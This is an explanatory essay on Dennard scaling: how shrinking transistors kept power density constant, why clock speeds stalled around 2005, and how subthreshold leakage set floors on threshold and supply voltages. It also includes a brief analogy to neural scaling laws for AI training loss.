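# The end of Dennard scaling: how far device physics foresaw it, and whether theory could foresee the end of AI loss curves

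## Chip clock speeds and the trend that ended around 2005

Dennard scaling is a rule for making transistors smaller. If a manufacturer shrinks a transistor's dimensions and voltages by the same factor, the heat that each unit of chip area gives off stays constant. Robert Dennard, an engineer at IBM, published the rule with five colleagues in 1974. Smaller transistors also switch faster, so for about thirty years chip makers could sell a faster processor with nearly every new generation. Since around 2005, clock speeds have risen only a little, although the number of transistors on a chip has kept growing.

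### Transistors, voltages and the clock

The transistor in nearly all digital chips is the MOSFET (metal–oxide–semiconductor field-effect transistor), which works as a switch. Two small regions of silicon at the chip's surface, the source and the drain, contain impurities that give them a surplus of free electrons. The channel between them contains impurities of the opposite kind and normally blocks current. Above the channel is a third terminal, the gate, separated from it by a thin film of oxide, an insulator that should carry no current. A voltage on the gate creates an electric field through the oxide that draws electrons into the channel, and current then flows from source to drain. When the voltage is removed, nearly all of the current stops.

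MOSFETs come in two mirror-image types, and most processors since the mid-1980s have combined them in circuits called CMOS to reduce heat. According to the US National Research Council's *The Future of Computing Performance* (2011), earlier circuits drew power all the time, whereas a CMOS circuit draws it almost only while its output is changing, which is about 1 percent of the time even in a busy chip.

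A chip's supply voltage drives its transistors. A wire at the supply voltage represents a 1, and a wire at zero volts represents a 0. The threshold voltage is the gate voltage at which a transistor turns on. Transistors switch quickly when the supply voltage is well above the threshold, but if the threshold is too close to zero, current leaks through transistors that are meant to be off.

A processor works in step with a regular electrical pulse called the clock, and its clock speed is the number of clock cycles per second. During each cycle, signals must pass through a chain of logic gates and settle before the next pulse arrives. (A logic gate is a small circuit of several transistors, which is different from the gate of a single transistor.) Engineers can raise the clock speed by using faster transistors or by pipelining, which divides the work into smaller steps, as on an assembly line,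 so that signals pass through a shorter chain in each cycle.

Clock speeds rose partly because chip designers split the work of each instruction into more pipeline stages. Danowitz, Kelley and colleagues, in *CPU DB*, a Stanford database of 790 commercial processors, count two stages in Intel's 80386, a chip of the mid-1980s, and thirty or more in the Pentium 4 of 2004. They estimate that if clocks had only kept pace with the speed of the transistors, processors in 2012 would have run at around 500 megahertz (million cycles a second). The rise in clock speeds therefore overstates what smaller transistors contributed by themselves.

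### The record from 1971 to 2026

The dated figures below for the early chips come from Danowitz and colleagues, the encyclopedia entry *Clock rate*, and Gruener's news item *Intel cancels top-speed Pentium 4 chip* (October 2004). Two of the later figures come from Silicon Semiconductor's *Intel stops the clock race* (2004) and TweakTown's *AMD Ryzen 7 9850X3D announced, the world's fastest gaming CPU levels up* (2026).

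| Date | Processor | Clock speed | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971 | Intel 4004, the first single-chip microprocessor | 0.74 MHz | Danowitz and colleagues |
| 1979 | Intel 8088 | 5 MHz | Gruener |
| 1992 | Hewlett-Packard and Digital Equipment processors | above 100 MHz | *Clock rate* |
| October 2004 | Fastest Intel chip on sale | 3.6 GHz | Silicon Semiconductor |
| Late 2004 | Top speed of the Pentium 4 | 3.8 GHz | Gruener |
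| 2026 | AMD Ryzen 7 9850X3D | 5.6 GHz (peak) | TweakTown |

Clock speed increased about 760-fold in the twenty-five years from the 8088 to the last Pentium 4, doubling about every 2.6 years. If that pace had held, desktop processors would have passed 1,000 gigahertz (billion cycles a second) before 2026.

Intel's Core i9-14900KS peaks at 6.2 GHz, somewhat above AMD's 5.6 GHz, but Intel's later chips have lower peaks. Cnews.cz's *Kompletní specifikace nové generace procesorů Intel unikly* lists 5.7 GHz for the Core Ultra 9 285K and 5.5 GHz for its refreshed version. The generation due in early 2027 also stops at 5.5 GHz, if the leaked document behind Tom's Hardware's *7 new Intel Nova Lake-S Core Ultra 4000-series CPUs detailed* is accurate. These are all "boost" speeds, which a processor reaches temporarily when heat and workload allow. The leaked document lists a base speed of 3.3 GHz for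 the fastest cores, lower than the 3.8 GHz at which the Pentium 4 of 2004 ordinarily ran.

Sources disagree about when clock speeds stopped climbing. The National Research Council puts the break at around 2004. Danowitz and colleagues write that frequencies have stagnated since 2000, which looks early because Intel's top speed was still rising in 2004. *Dennard scaling a necessary condition for Moore's law*, a post on the blog The Shape of Code, gives 2007, when manufacturers redesigned the gate and its insulating film. "Around 2005" is a reasonable compromise, and a difference of a year either way doesn't affect the argument.

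### How the turn showed itself

In February 2004 Intel launched a new version of the Pentium 4, code-named Prescott, on a manufacturing process with features of 90 nanometres, down from the previous industry standard of 130 (Intel, 2004). It planned to release two successors in 2005, a desktop chip code-named Tejas and a server chip code-named Jayhawk, but cancelled both on 7 May 2004.

Intel attributed the cancellation to its product plans rather than to heat. Its spokesman Bill Kircos told eWeek that Intel would have dual-core chips (two processors on one piece of silicon) across its whole line by the end of 2005, and that it made no sense to have customers adopt Tejas only to replace it soon afterwards. R&D World's *Intel Scraps Tejas, Will Focus On Dual-Core Processors* instead attributed the decision to trouble making high-frequency processors at 90 nanometres and to their power consumption.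 In the same report, Nathan Brookwood, an analyst at Insight64, wondered whether Intel had moved because dual-core was looking better or because the other path was looking worse.

Ten days later there was much more evidence for the second reading. In a *New York Times* report excerpted in MacDailyNews' *Intel hits ‘thermal wall’ with inefficient microprocessors* (2004), John Markoff wrote that Intel had publicly acknowledged hitting a "thermal wall". Intel's president, Paul Otellini, called the change "a very hard toggle of our product line". The Kurzweil Library's *Intel’s Big Shift After Hitting Technical Wall*, which summarises the same story, quotes Bernard Meyerson, a chief technologist at IBM, as saying that "classical scaling is dead" because the most critical layers in a transistor had become only five or six atoms thick, and current escaped through them even when the transistor was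 off.

An analyst in InternetNews' *Intel's Menu Chocked with Dual-Core, Mobile Chips* pointed out that Intel's Otellini had denied any power problem at 90 nanometres while also talking of "hitting a power wall". Intel had arguably made its own position worse. Markoff reported that IBM, which had put less weight on clock speed, was making a 90-nanometre chip for Apple that needed less power than comparable Intel parts. MacDailyNews, an Apple enthusiasts' site, had every reason to welcome this, but it fits the finding by Danowitz and colleagues that very long pipelines are fast but waste energy. IBM's designs eased the power problem somewhat, but Meyerson's remark suggests that IBM did not expect them to restore the old trend.

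Intel had promised a 4 GHz Pentium 4 for the end of 2004, then in the summer postponed it to early 2005. On 14 October 2004 the company cancelled it altogether (Hachman, 2004, *Intel Cancels 4-GHz Pentium 4*). The magazine Silicon Semiconductor took this as another sign that scaling was breaking down, since power density was no longer roughly constant and leakage was adding to the heat. It added that processors were already faster than the memory that supplied their data, so part of any extra speed was lost waiting for data.

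By then Intel had decided to sell processors by model number instead of clock speed. Its slides for the next Pentium 4 included the phrase "adding value beyond GHz", and AnandTech asked what had become of "the 10 GHz space". According to an article in Berkeley Lab's news archive, as late as 2005 a chip roadmap still projected processors well above 20 GHz by 2013.

### Three trends under one name

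The end of the rise in clock speeds around 2005 was not the end of Moore's law, though people often describe it that way. The confusion is understandable because, as The Economist (2004) observed, most people experienced Moore's law as a yearly rise in clock speed. Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, had made a claim about the number of transistors on a chip, not about speed or heat. According to the National Research Council, the law originally referred to the most economical rate at which to increase that number.

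Transistor counts kept growing after the clock-speed trend ended. The 4004 had 2,300 transistors, and the processors of 2012 had billions. Danowitz and colleagues find that in the twenty-five years after the 80386, the number per chip grew 16,000-fold while the area of a single transistor shrank by a factor of almost 4,000. Larger chips account for a good part of the remaining growth. In 2011, seven years after the clock-speed break, the National Research Council described the growth in transistors as unabated. Its later course is less clear. The Shape of Code dates a slowdown in shrinking to around 2014, and notes that some people date the death of Moore's law to 2010 while Intel still says the law is alive.

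Growth in clock speed slowed sharply, and single-processor performance slowed with it. The National Research Council, using clock rate as its measure, estimates that performance grew by a factor of about 100 per decade before 2004 and about 2 per decade afterwards.

Power per unit of area rose more than 32-fold between the 80386 and 2005, according to Danowitz and colleagues' figures, and only then began to fall. Under Dennard scaling it should have stayed constant, and people usually describe the period as if it had. One cause of the rise was that manufacturers kept the supply voltage at 5 volts through the late 1980s and early 1990s, when the scaling rule required lowering it. Another was pipelining, which raised clock speeds faster than transistor speeds.

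Chip makers could break the rule for so long because early processors produced much less heat than a fan can remove. The National Research Council puts the limit for an air-cooled chip at about 130 watts. By 2004 the fastest processors were close to that limit, and engineers could no longer keep lowering the supply voltage, mostly because of leakage. They might have managed either problem alone, but together the two meant that a faster clock would produce more heat than a fan could remove.

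Each new generation still gave manufacturers more transistors but no more power to run them, so they turned to putting several cores on a chip. Brookwood explained in May 2004 that two cores can use the same number of transistors as one elaborate processor but can run at lower frequencies and voltages. IBM and Sun Microsystems had already adopted this approach in their server chips. The practice was well established by 2026, when Intel (2026) advertised more cores in its March refresh of its desktop line.

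Software had to change to benefit from multiple cores. Most programs were written as one long sequence of steps, and such a program runs no faster on eight cores than on one. The National Research Council worried in 2011 that growth in computing performance would end if programmers could not learn to divide up the work.

### What a forecast of a limit can give

A prediction that a trend like this will end can include any of three things: the cause that will stop it, the point at which that cause will take effect, and the date when the trend will reach that point. The point is a value of the quantity that drives the trend, which for chips is transistor size.

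Forecasts of a trend's end often omit its cause, its date or the physical threshold at which it will occur. In October 2004 Intel's chief executive, Craig Barrett, said that Moore's law would hold for at least another ten to fifteen years, according to The Economist, which gives only a loose date. The National Research Council warned in 2011 that power would limit all computing systems, including parallel ones, within a decade, which gives a cause and a date but no threshold. The Shape of Code, looking back, gives causes and thresholds. Leakage became significant once the insulating film was less than seven atoms thick, and supply voltages proved hard to bring below 1 volt.

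Predicting why a trend will end, at what point, and in what year takes different kinds of knowledge. Physics can identify the cause and, with good measurements, the point. The point also depends on how much heat people will tolerate, since a phone becomes too hot at a few watts and a desktop computer at a hundred or more. Predicting the year also requires knowing how fast companies will shrink their transistors and what tricks they will find along the way, and device physics can't predict either. A forecaster can therefore be right about the cause and wrong about the year by a wide margin, while someone who merely extends a line on a chart may get the year right by luck.

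Artificial intelligence now has a trend that raises the same questions. A language model is a program with an enormous number of adjustable values, called parameters, which are set by training on large amounts of text. The text is split into tokens, each roughly a word or part of one. During training the model gets better at predicting the next token, and the loss measures how badly it still does so. Researchers have found that the loss falls in a regular way as they increase the model's size, the amount of text or the amount of computation, and they call a formula fitted to that fall a neural scaling law. Developers plan very expensive training runs around such formulas, much as chip makers once planned products around the next step in clock speed. But a fitted formula describes only the range over which the loss has been measured. Predicting whether the loss will keep falling beyond that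 range requires a theory of why it falls, and it is not yet clear whether any existing theory of training can predict why, at what point or when the fall will end.

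## Dennard's rules: smaller transistors at constant power density

In 1970 IBM was looking for a memory to fill the gap between magnetic disks, which were cheap but slow, and main memory, which was fast but expensive. Critchlow (1999), who managed the department that took on the problem, recalls in *MOSFET Scaling* that the target was a thousandth of a cent per bit, about a thousand times less than main memory then cost. To reach it, the group needed transistors with channels about 1 micrometre (µm, a thousandth of a millimetre) long, but its well-tested transistors had channels of about 5 µm.

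Critchlow and Dennard decided to shrink a large transistor whose behaviour they knew, keeping the electric fields inside it the same, rather than design a small one from scratch. The oxide would then be under no more strain than before, and the small transistor ought to behave like the large one. Within a few days Dennard and his colleague Fritz Gaensslen had worked out how to do this. Dennard, Gaensslen and colleagues published the full account in 1974 as *Design of Ion-Implanted MOSFET's with Very Small Physical Dimensions*.

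### Why shortening the channel is not enough

The source and the drain each have a depletion region around them, a zone of silicon that the local electric field has cleared of mobile charge. A higher drain voltage extends the drain's region further under the gate. If a manufacturer shortens the channel and changes nothing else, the two regions take up much of the space that the gate should control, and the transistor turns on at a lower gate voltage than its designer intended. In the commercial transistors of the early 1970s, which ran at up to 12 to 15 volts, this effect already limited channels to a minimum length of about 5 µm.

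The zones therefore have to shrink along with the channel. The width of a depletion region is

w = √(2εV / qN)

where V is the voltage across it, N is the concentration of impurities in the silicon (the doping), and ε and q are constants. If V falls by some factor κ (the Greek letter kappa) and N rises by the same factor, the fraction under the root falls by κ², and so w falls by κ. This gives the three rules. Divide every length by κ, including vertical ones such as the thickness of the oxide. Divide every voltage by κ. Multiply the doping by κ.

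### What follows from the three rules

The electric field across the oxide is the voltage divided by the oxide's thickness. Both fall by a factor of κ, so the field stays the same. The field is also unchanged at every corresponding point in the transistor, and since it sets the speed of the electrons, they move as fast as before.

The threshold voltage must also fall by a factor of κ, or the transistor would not turn on properly at the lower supply voltage. Most of the threshold is the voltage needed across the oxide to balance the fixed charge in the depletion region below. That charge per unit area is proportional to N times w, so it stays the same when N rises by κ and w falls by κ. Across an oxide κ times thinner, the same charge needs only 1/κ of the voltage. One part of the threshold, a voltage of less than a volt within the silicon itself, does not shrink. Dennard and colleagues compensated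 for this by adjusting a separate fixed voltage that chips of the time applied to the silicon underneath.

The current through a transistor that is switched on is

I = μ (ε/t) (W/L) (Vg − Vt − Vd/2) Vd

where μ measures how easily electrons move, ε is now the constant for the oxide, t is the oxide's thickness, W and L are the channel's width and length, and Vg, Vt and Vd are the gate, threshold and drain voltages. Thinning the oxide multiplies the current by κ. The ratio W/L stays the same. The bracket with the voltages falls by κ, and so does Vd. The current therefore falls by κ overall, and the transistor's resistance, V/I, is unchanged.

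Capacitance, C, is the charge needed to raise a circuit's voltage by one volt. It is proportional to area divided by insulator thickness, so it falls by a factor of κ²/κ, or κ. A circuit takes about CV/I to switch, which is the charge to be moved, CV, divided by the current, I. C, V and I each fall by a factor of κ, so the delay does too, and the circuit can run κ times faster. The power a circuit uses, VI, falls by a factor of κ². Its area falls by the same factor, so power per unit of area does not change.

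For CMOS chips, engineers usually write the power as CV²f, where f is how often the circuit switches. Scaling multiplies C by 1/κ, V² by 1/κ² and f by κ, so the power again scales as 1/κ². This form separates the effect of the voltage from the effect of the clock.

### Two examples

The paper uses κ = 5. The channel shortens from 5 µm to 1 µm, and the oxide thins from 100 nm to 20 nm. The doping rises from 5 × 10¹⁵ to 2.5 × 10¹⁶ atoms per cubic centimetre. The threshold voltage drops from about 2 volts to 0.4, and the maximum drain voltage from 15 volts to 3. The maximum drain voltage divided by the oxide thickness therefore stays at 0.15 volts per nanometre.

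Manufacturers took smaller steps, shrinking the smallest features to about 70 percent of their previous size in each generation, which means κ of about 1.4. In *Design challenges of technology scaling* (1999), Intel's Shekhar Borkar lists the goals for each generation as 30 percent less delay, a clock about 43 percent faster, twice the transistor density and about 65 percent less energy per switching event. He adds that these goals follow from scaling theory. As ratios to the previous generation, they are all powers of 0.7, allowing for rounding.

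| Quantity | Factor | κ = 5 | κ = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channel length and width, oxide thickness | 1/κ | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Supply and threshold voltage | 1/κ | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Doping | κ | 5 | 1.4 |
| Electric field | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Current per transistor | 1/κ | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Capacitance per circuit | 1/κ | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Delay per circuit | 1/κ | 0.2 | 0.71 |
| Power per circuit | 1/κ² | 0.04 | 0.51 |
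| Energy per switching event | 1/κ³ | 0.008 | 0.36 |
| Circuits in the same area | κ² | 25 | 1.96 |
| Power density | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Suppose a chip has 50 million transistors and runs at 1 GHz on 1.4 volts, using 60 watts. One generation later, a chip of the same size has 98 million transistors and runs at 1.4 GHz on 1 volt. It still uses 60 watts, so the same fan can cool it.

### The experiment

To test the rules, Dennard's group made transistors in two sizes, the larger with a 1000-ångström oxide and the smaller with a 200-ångström oxide. They measured the current through each as they varied the drain and gate voltages, and corrected for differences in channel shape. When they plotted the smaller transistor's results with both the voltage and current scales reduced by a factor of five, the two sets of curves looked nearly the same. The threshold voltage, which they found by extending the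 straight part of the turn-on curve down to zero current, had also fallen by a factor of five.

Dennard and his colleagues thought the exact match in current was probably luck, since they did not know the channel lengths precisely. More accurate measurements of larger transistors on the same chip showed that electrons moved about 10 percent less easily in the more heavily doped silicon, so the small transistor should carry a little less current than the rules predict. They also reported an exception to the rules, which did not hold at all for current below the threshold.

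The experiment showed that a single transistor, shrunk fivefold in one step, follows the scaling rules once it is on. For circuits, Dennard and colleagues calculated the delay, power per circuit and power density rather than measuring them. They called their argument a simplified treatment, and it assumes, for instance, that stray resistances are negligible or don't change. The paper's most famous result, constant power density, is therefore a deduction from measured transistors, though a short one with few places to go wrong.

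Wires benefit less from scaling than transistors do, and the paper has a separate table for them. When a wire shrinks in all directions, its cross-section falls by a factor of κ² but its length only by κ, so its resistance rises by κ. Its capacitance falls by κ, so a signal takes the same time to travel along it, while the transistors at either end speed up. The current density also rises by κ, which makes the wire less reliable. Dennard and his colleagues thought designers could get round this by widening the lines that carry power. Manufacturers later did roughly that, and according to Critchlow they also made wires thicker than the rules prescribe, added more layers of them and eventually switched to copper.

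The paper's ion-implanted transistor departs from strict scaling. Its oxide is 350 ångströms thick instead of 200, which was easier to make reliably, and it runs on 4 volts instead of 3. Dennard and his colleagues compensated for the thicker oxide and higher voltage with ion implantation, which fires impurity atoms into the silicon at controlled depths. They expected about the same delay and power as from the directly scaled version.

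Dennard presented the work at a conference in Washington in December 1972. He later recalled a lot of laughter when he mentioned a 200-ångström insulator, because many people thought 1000 ångströms was near the practical limit. By the late 1990s, companies were developing chips with oxide insulators about 40 ångströms thick.

More evidence came in 1975, when the IBM group shrank an existing 8-kilobit memory chip from 3.75 µm features to 1.25 µm. Critchlow says the chip worked, but only after a colleague, Hwa Yu, developed a new etching process, since existing ones could make isolated transistors of that size but not densely packed ones. He adds that the chip had a major impact on the industry. Critchlow was not a neutral witness, but Intel's Mark Bohr similarly says, in *A 30 Year Retrospective on Dennard's MOSFET Scaling Paper* (2007), that the scaling rules became a roadmap for the industry,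 with a new generation of transistors about every three years in the 1970s and 1980s.

### Why clocks rose faster than the rules allow

With κ = 1.4, each generation should have made clocks 1.4 times faster. *2001 Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors* (Allan, Edenfeld and colleagues, 2002) reports that clock speeds actually doubled each generation. The article summarises the International Technology Roadmap for Semiconductors (ITRS), the industry's shared tables of targets for future chips. According to the chapter on processors in the ITRS's *System Drivers* (2001), faster transistors contributed a factor of about 1.4, and putting fewer logic gates between one clock pulse and the next contributed another 1.4.

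To separate the two, engineers need a measure of the work done in a clock cycle that doesn't depend on transistor speed. They use as a unit the delay of an inverter, the simplest logic gate, which turns a 1 into a 0 and a 0 into a 1. A gate's delay depends on how much capacitance it has to charge, so the load is fixed at four copies of the inverter, and the unit is called the "fan-out-of-4" delay, or FO4. The unit works because, as Danowitz and colleagues point out, the delays of different kinds of logic gate shrink in similar proportion from one generation to the next. A clock period of 26 FO4 leaves time for a chain of about 26 such inverters, whatever the size of the transistors.

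In the tables in Kahng (2002), *ITRS-2001 Overview*, the basic delay CV/I of a fast transistor in 2001 is 1.63 picoseconds (trillionths of a second). The roadmap takes one FO4 to be roughly 14 times that, or about 23 picoseconds. A clock cycle of 26 FO4 therefore lasts about 593 picoseconds, which gives a clock speed of just under 1.7 GHz. Kahng lists 1,684 MHz for that year. Designers could have reached a higher speed on the same transistors by using fewer FO4 per cycle, and for years they did this with each new generation.

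The even split is a rule of thumb. In the roadmap, the clock period falls from 32 FO4 in the 180 nm generation to 26 in the 130 nm one, an improvement of only 1.23 times. Critchlow estimates that clock speeds rose about 3,000-fold in twenty-five years and that transistors became about 100 times faster between 1975 and 2000, which leaves a factor of 30 for better circuits, CMOS and improved processor design. An even split would have given about 55 to each. Borkar says only that shorter chains of gates "could be one reason" for the doubling.

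There is also a limit to how short the chain can get. The roadmap's engineers estimated that a clock pulse shorter than 6 to 8 FO4 cannot be generated cleanly, and that each pipeline stage uses 2 or 3 FO4 just for the circuit that holds its result. They put the practical minimum at 14 to 16 FO4, because a processor must be able to fetch data from its nearest memory and add two 64-bit numbers. The chain could therefore be shortened from its starting point of 26 FO4 by less than a factor of two.

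### The 5-volt years

Manufacturers followed the rules for dimensions much more closely than the rules for voltage. Early MOSFET chips ran on 10 to 20 volts. In the 1970s the industry settled on 5 volts so that the chips could work alongside TTL, an older and widely used family of logic chips. For many designs, 5 volts was at first lower than necessary, and Critchlow notes that this made them slower.

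Problems arose as transistors kept shrinking while the voltage stayed the same. The paper's example uses 15 volts for a 5 µm channel, or 3 volts per micrometre. At that ratio, 5 volts suits a channel of about 1.7 µm. Critchlow says improved transistor designs eventually extended the 5-volt standard to channels of about 0.6 µm, for which the ratio would give 1.8 volts.

Shrinking a transistor without lowering its voltage makes it faster than Dennard's rules would, but greatly increases its power density. With V fixed, the current rises by a factor of κ instead of falling. Capacitance still falls by κ, so the delay CV/I falls by κ². But the power per circuit, VI, rises by κ while the area falls by κ², so power density rises by κ³. For the chip in the example above, one generation at constant voltage would raise the power from 60 watts to about 165. In real transistors, speed and heat rose less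 than this because electrons reach a top speed in a strong field. The stronger fields also raised concerns about reliability.

The industry kept 5 volts partly because it had invested so much in 5-volt parts. Critchlow describes strong resistance from systems and marketing people when engineers began to consider 3.3 volts in the mid-1980s. Another reason was that 5-volt chips could be made more uniform in speed. A 5-volt transistor can match the speed of a 3.3-volt one with a longer channel, and a manufacturing error of a given size matters less in a longer channel.

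*Scaling, Power, and the Future of CMOS* (Horowitz, Alon and colleagues, 2005) describes how chips of the older nMOS type, which drew current continuously, went from one watt to more than ten as they grew more complex. A CMOS processor used about a tenth as much power as a similar nMOS one. That saving let manufacturers keep the supply at 5 volts for four generations, from 2 µm in the early 1980s to 0.5 µm in the mid-1990s. Power and reliability then forced them to lower it, and leading products moved to 3.3, 2.5 and 1.8 volts within about a decade.

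Sources differ on how closely the voltage followed the rules once it began to fall. Horowitz and colleagues find that it roughly tracked feature size, at 10 volts per micrometre, until the 130 nm generation. Danowitz and colleagues, in a later analysis that shares an author, find that it fell only with about the square root of feature size. Part of the disagreement seems to arise because the first trend starts at 5 volts, for half-micrometre chips, and the second starts after the drop to 3.3 volts. The roadmap's figures support the slower fall. In them, voltage historically fell to 0.85 times its previous value each generation, instead of the ideal 0.7, and a square-root trend would give 0.84.

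Power density is proportional to CV²f, where C is the capacitance per unit area, V the voltage and f the clock frequency. Each generation multiplies C by 1.43. If voltage and frequency scale ideally, power density stays constant, but if voltage falls only to 0.85 of its previous value while frequency doubles, power density roughly doubles.

Danowitz and colleagues do a similar calculation for the period from Intel's 80386 to the Pentium 4. Feature size shrank by a factor of 16, supply voltage fell by a factor of only 4, and clock frequency rose by a factor of 200, so power density should have risen 200-fold. Under Dennard's rules, all three factors would have been 16. The voltage was therefore four times too high, which multiplies power by 16 because power depends on the square of voltage, and the clock was 12.5 times too fast. Horowitz and colleagues attribute the rise in power mainly to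 designers' pursuit of speed through deeper pipelines and better circuits. By these figures, voltage mattered at least as much, though the two effects are hard to separate because a higher voltage also allows a faster clock.

The measured rise was 32-fold because designers had made up much of the difference with better circuits and with methods such as clock gating, which stops the clock in idle parts of the chip. Danowitz and colleagues estimate that such methods had cut power to about an eighth of what a scaled-up 80386 would use at the same performance. The saving grew for years and then levelled off. From the 130 nm generation onward, the supply voltage fell slowly or not at all.

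## Why the rules failed: leakage, supply voltage and heat

Dennard's rules lower every voltage in step with the transistor's dimensions, including the threshold voltage. The current that flows below the threshold voltage does not scale this way, as the IBM group noticed in its 1974 experiment. For about twenty-five years this hardly mattered, because thresholds were high enough to keep that current negligible. Once thresholds had fallen to a few tenths of a volt, this leakage current used a noticeable part of a chip's power, and manufacturers could not lower thresholds much further. The supply voltage then had to stop falling too, and smaller transistors began to produce more heat per unit of area.

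### Why a transistor leaks when it is off

An energy barrier in the channel separates the source from the drain. A voltage on the gate lowers the barrier and lets electrons across. With no voltage on the gate, the barrier has its full height, which is proportional to the threshold voltage. But heat keeps the electrons in the source in random motion, and at any moment a few have enough energy to cross it anyway. Engineers call this flow subthreshold leakage.

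The share of electrons above a given energy falls exponentially with that energy, at a rate that depends on kT, where T is the absolute temperature and k is Boltzmann's constant, which converts temperature into energy. Dividing kT by the charge of an electron, q, gives a voltage, which is about 26 millivolts (mV) at room temperature. Raising the barrier by 2.3 times this voltage, or 60 mV, cuts the leakage by a factor of ten. (The 2.3 is the natural logarithm of 10.)

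A real transistor needs more than 60 mV on its gate for each factor of ten, because part of the gate voltage never reaches the barrier. Yuan Taur, in *CMOS design near the limit of scaling* (2002), writes the voltage needed as

S = m × 2.3 kT/q

where m is at least 1 and depends on the design. For a flat transistor, m is roughly 1 + 3t/w, where t is the thickness of the oxide and w is the depth of the depletion region under the gate. Taur considers 1.3 a reasonable upper limit for m, which gives about 80 mV per factor of ten at room temperature.

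Dennard's rules divide both t and w by κ, so their ratio, and therefore m, stays the same. Since k and q are constants of nature, S does not change when a transistor shrinks, but the threshold voltage falls. In the 1974 example, the threshold dropped from 2 volts to 0.4 volts. At 80 mV per factor of ten, the current through a switched-off transistor would in principle be 25 factors of ten below its value at the threshold before scaling, and 5 factors of ten below it afterwards. A second fivefold reduction, to 0.08 volts, would leave one factor of ten, and the transistor would barely turn off.

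### A floor under the threshold voltage

Taur gives the power that a chip loses to this leakage while it is doing nothing as

P = W Vdd I₀ exp(−qVt / mkT)

Here W is the combined width of all the transistors that are off, Vdd is the supply voltage, Vt is the threshold voltage, and I₀ is the current per micrometre of width at the threshold. For transistors with channels of about 100 nm, I₀ is between 1 and 10 microamps. Leakage is proportional to W, Vdd and I₀, but the threshold voltage and the temperature appear in the exponent.

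Leakage is highest when a chip is hot, so Taur uses 100 °C as the worst case. At that temperature kT/q is about 32 mV. With m at 1.2, lowering the threshold voltage by 89 mV, which Taur rounds to 0.1 volts, raises leakage tenfold.

He then considers a chip with 100 million transistors and estimates that each can be allowed to leak a few times 10⁻⁸ amps on average. At 3 × 10⁻⁸ amps, the whole chip leaks 3 amps, or 3 watts from a 1-volt supply. Taur concludes that the threshold can't go below about 0.2 volts at 100 °C, which is consistent with his formula. At 0.2 volts the exponential is about 0.0056, so a transistor 1 µm wide leaks between 6 and 56 nanoamps, a range that includes the permitted leakage. With a threshold of 0.1 volts, the same chip would leak about 30 watts while idle. High-end processors at the time used 50 to 100 watts for all their switching.

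Thermodynamics fixes the 60 mV figure for any transistor that works by raising and lowering a barrier at room temperature, but the 0.2 volt floor also depends on how many transistors the chip has, how hot it runs and how much leakage its designers will accept. Because the relation is exponential, these factors have little effect on the floor. Accepting ten times as much leakage lowers it by only about 0.1 volts, and putting ten times as many transistors on the chip raises it by about 0.1 volts. Someone in 2002 could therefore estimate the floor to within a tenth of a volt or so without knowing much about future chips.

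In 2005, Horowitz and colleagues arrived at nearly the same value by looking for the combination of threshold and supply voltage that used the least energy at a given speed, rather than by setting a maximum for leakage. A lower threshold makes a transistor leak more, but it also makes the transistor faster, so the chip can reach the same speed on a lower supply voltage and use less energy for switching. For an inverter of the 90 nm generation at 80 °C with a 1-volt supply, the best threshold was 0.182 volts.

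Total energy is lowest when leakage uses about 30 percent as much power as switching, and it changes by less than 10 percent when that ratio is anywhere from 20 to 100 percent. Horowitz and colleagues conclude that the large rise in leakage in the chips of the early 2000s was intentional, since designers accepted it to reduce total power. Lowering the threshold voltage had carried almost no penalty until leakage reached this optimum, but lowering it further would have raised total power.

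Dennard, Cai and Kumar (2006), in *A Perspective on Today's Scaling Challenges and Possible Future Directions*, place the turning point at the 90 nm generation, when supply voltages were between 1 and 1.2 volts. Lowering both the supply and threshold voltages again in the next generation would have made chips use more power for the same performance than leaving both unchanged.

### Why the supply voltage stopped too

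Leakage limits how far the threshold voltage can fall, which in turn limits the supply voltage. The current through a transistor that is on depends on how far the supply voltage is above the threshold. If the threshold stays at 0.2 volts while the supply falls towards it, the current shrinks quickly and the chip slows down. Taur measures this by the ratio of threshold to supply voltage, which he wants to be about 0.3 for fast chips.

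Taur puts the minimum supply voltage at about 1.0 volts. Dividing the minimum threshold of 0.2 volts by the 0.3 ratio of threshold to supply voltage gives only 0.67 volts, and he doesn't explain the difference. Manufacturing variation probably accounts for some of it. The 0.2 volts is a minimum for the leakiest transistors on a hot chip, so a typical transistor needs a higher threshold, and a typical threshold of 0.3 volts would give a supply of 1.0 volts. Dennard and colleagues report that chips made in 2006 varied in leakage by a factor of ten, equivalent to a threshold difference of about 0.1 volts at high temperature. They calculate that a chip without this variation could do the same work with about half the energy.

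Memory also limits how low the supply voltage can go. Processors hold much of their working data in cells of six transistors each, and random differences between those transistors can make a cell lose its contents when the supply voltage is low. In 2006 Dennard and colleagues wrote that further shrinking would make this problem worse.

The minimum supply voltage is therefore less fixed than the minimum threshold voltage, and better manufacturing can lower it somewhat. Leakage had also been slowing the fall in supply voltage for some time before 2005. Dennard and colleagues find from the IBM group's records that voltage had fallen only in proportion to the square root of channel length. They think engineers chose this slower reduction partly to keep leakage from growing too quickly.

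### Heat at a fixed voltage

Power density is proportional to CV²f, where C is capacitance per unit area, V is supply voltage and f is clock frequency. Under Dennard's rules it stays constant because, in each generation, C and f each rise by a factor of κ while V² falls by a factor of κ².

If the voltage stays fixed and the frequency still rises by a factor of κ, power density rises by κ × 1 × κ, or κ², which nearly doubles it in a generation with κ = 1.4. The κ³ rise calculated earlier for the 5-volt years was based on transistors becoming κ² times faster at a fixed voltage. Dennard and colleagues assume they become only κ times faster. Part of the difference arises because electrons in a short channel move less easily when the field is strong, and the rest comes from unwanted resistance and capacitance.

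The table applies this to a chip that uses 60 watts and keeps the same area.

| Change per generation (κ = 1.4) | C per area | V² | f | Power density | Power after one generation | Power after two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dennard's rules | 1.4 | 0.51 | 1.4 | 1 | 60 W | 60 W |
| Fixed voltage, faster clock | 1.4 | 1 | 1.4 | 1.96 | 118 W | 230 W |
| Fixed voltage, same clock | 1.4 | 1 | 1 | 1.4 | 84 W | 118 W |

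A fan can remove about 130 watts from a processor. If the clock sped up each generation at a fixed voltage, a chip would get close to that limit after one generation and far exceed it after two. Many processors in the early 2000s already used more than 60 watts, so they started closer to the limit. Keeping the clock speed constant helps, but a chip full of transistors would still pass 130 watts in the third generation.

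If the voltage stays fixed, the current in each square micrometre of wire also rises, by the same factor of κ² as the heat. Strong currents gradually push the metal atoms out of place, a process called electromigration, and can eventually break the wire.

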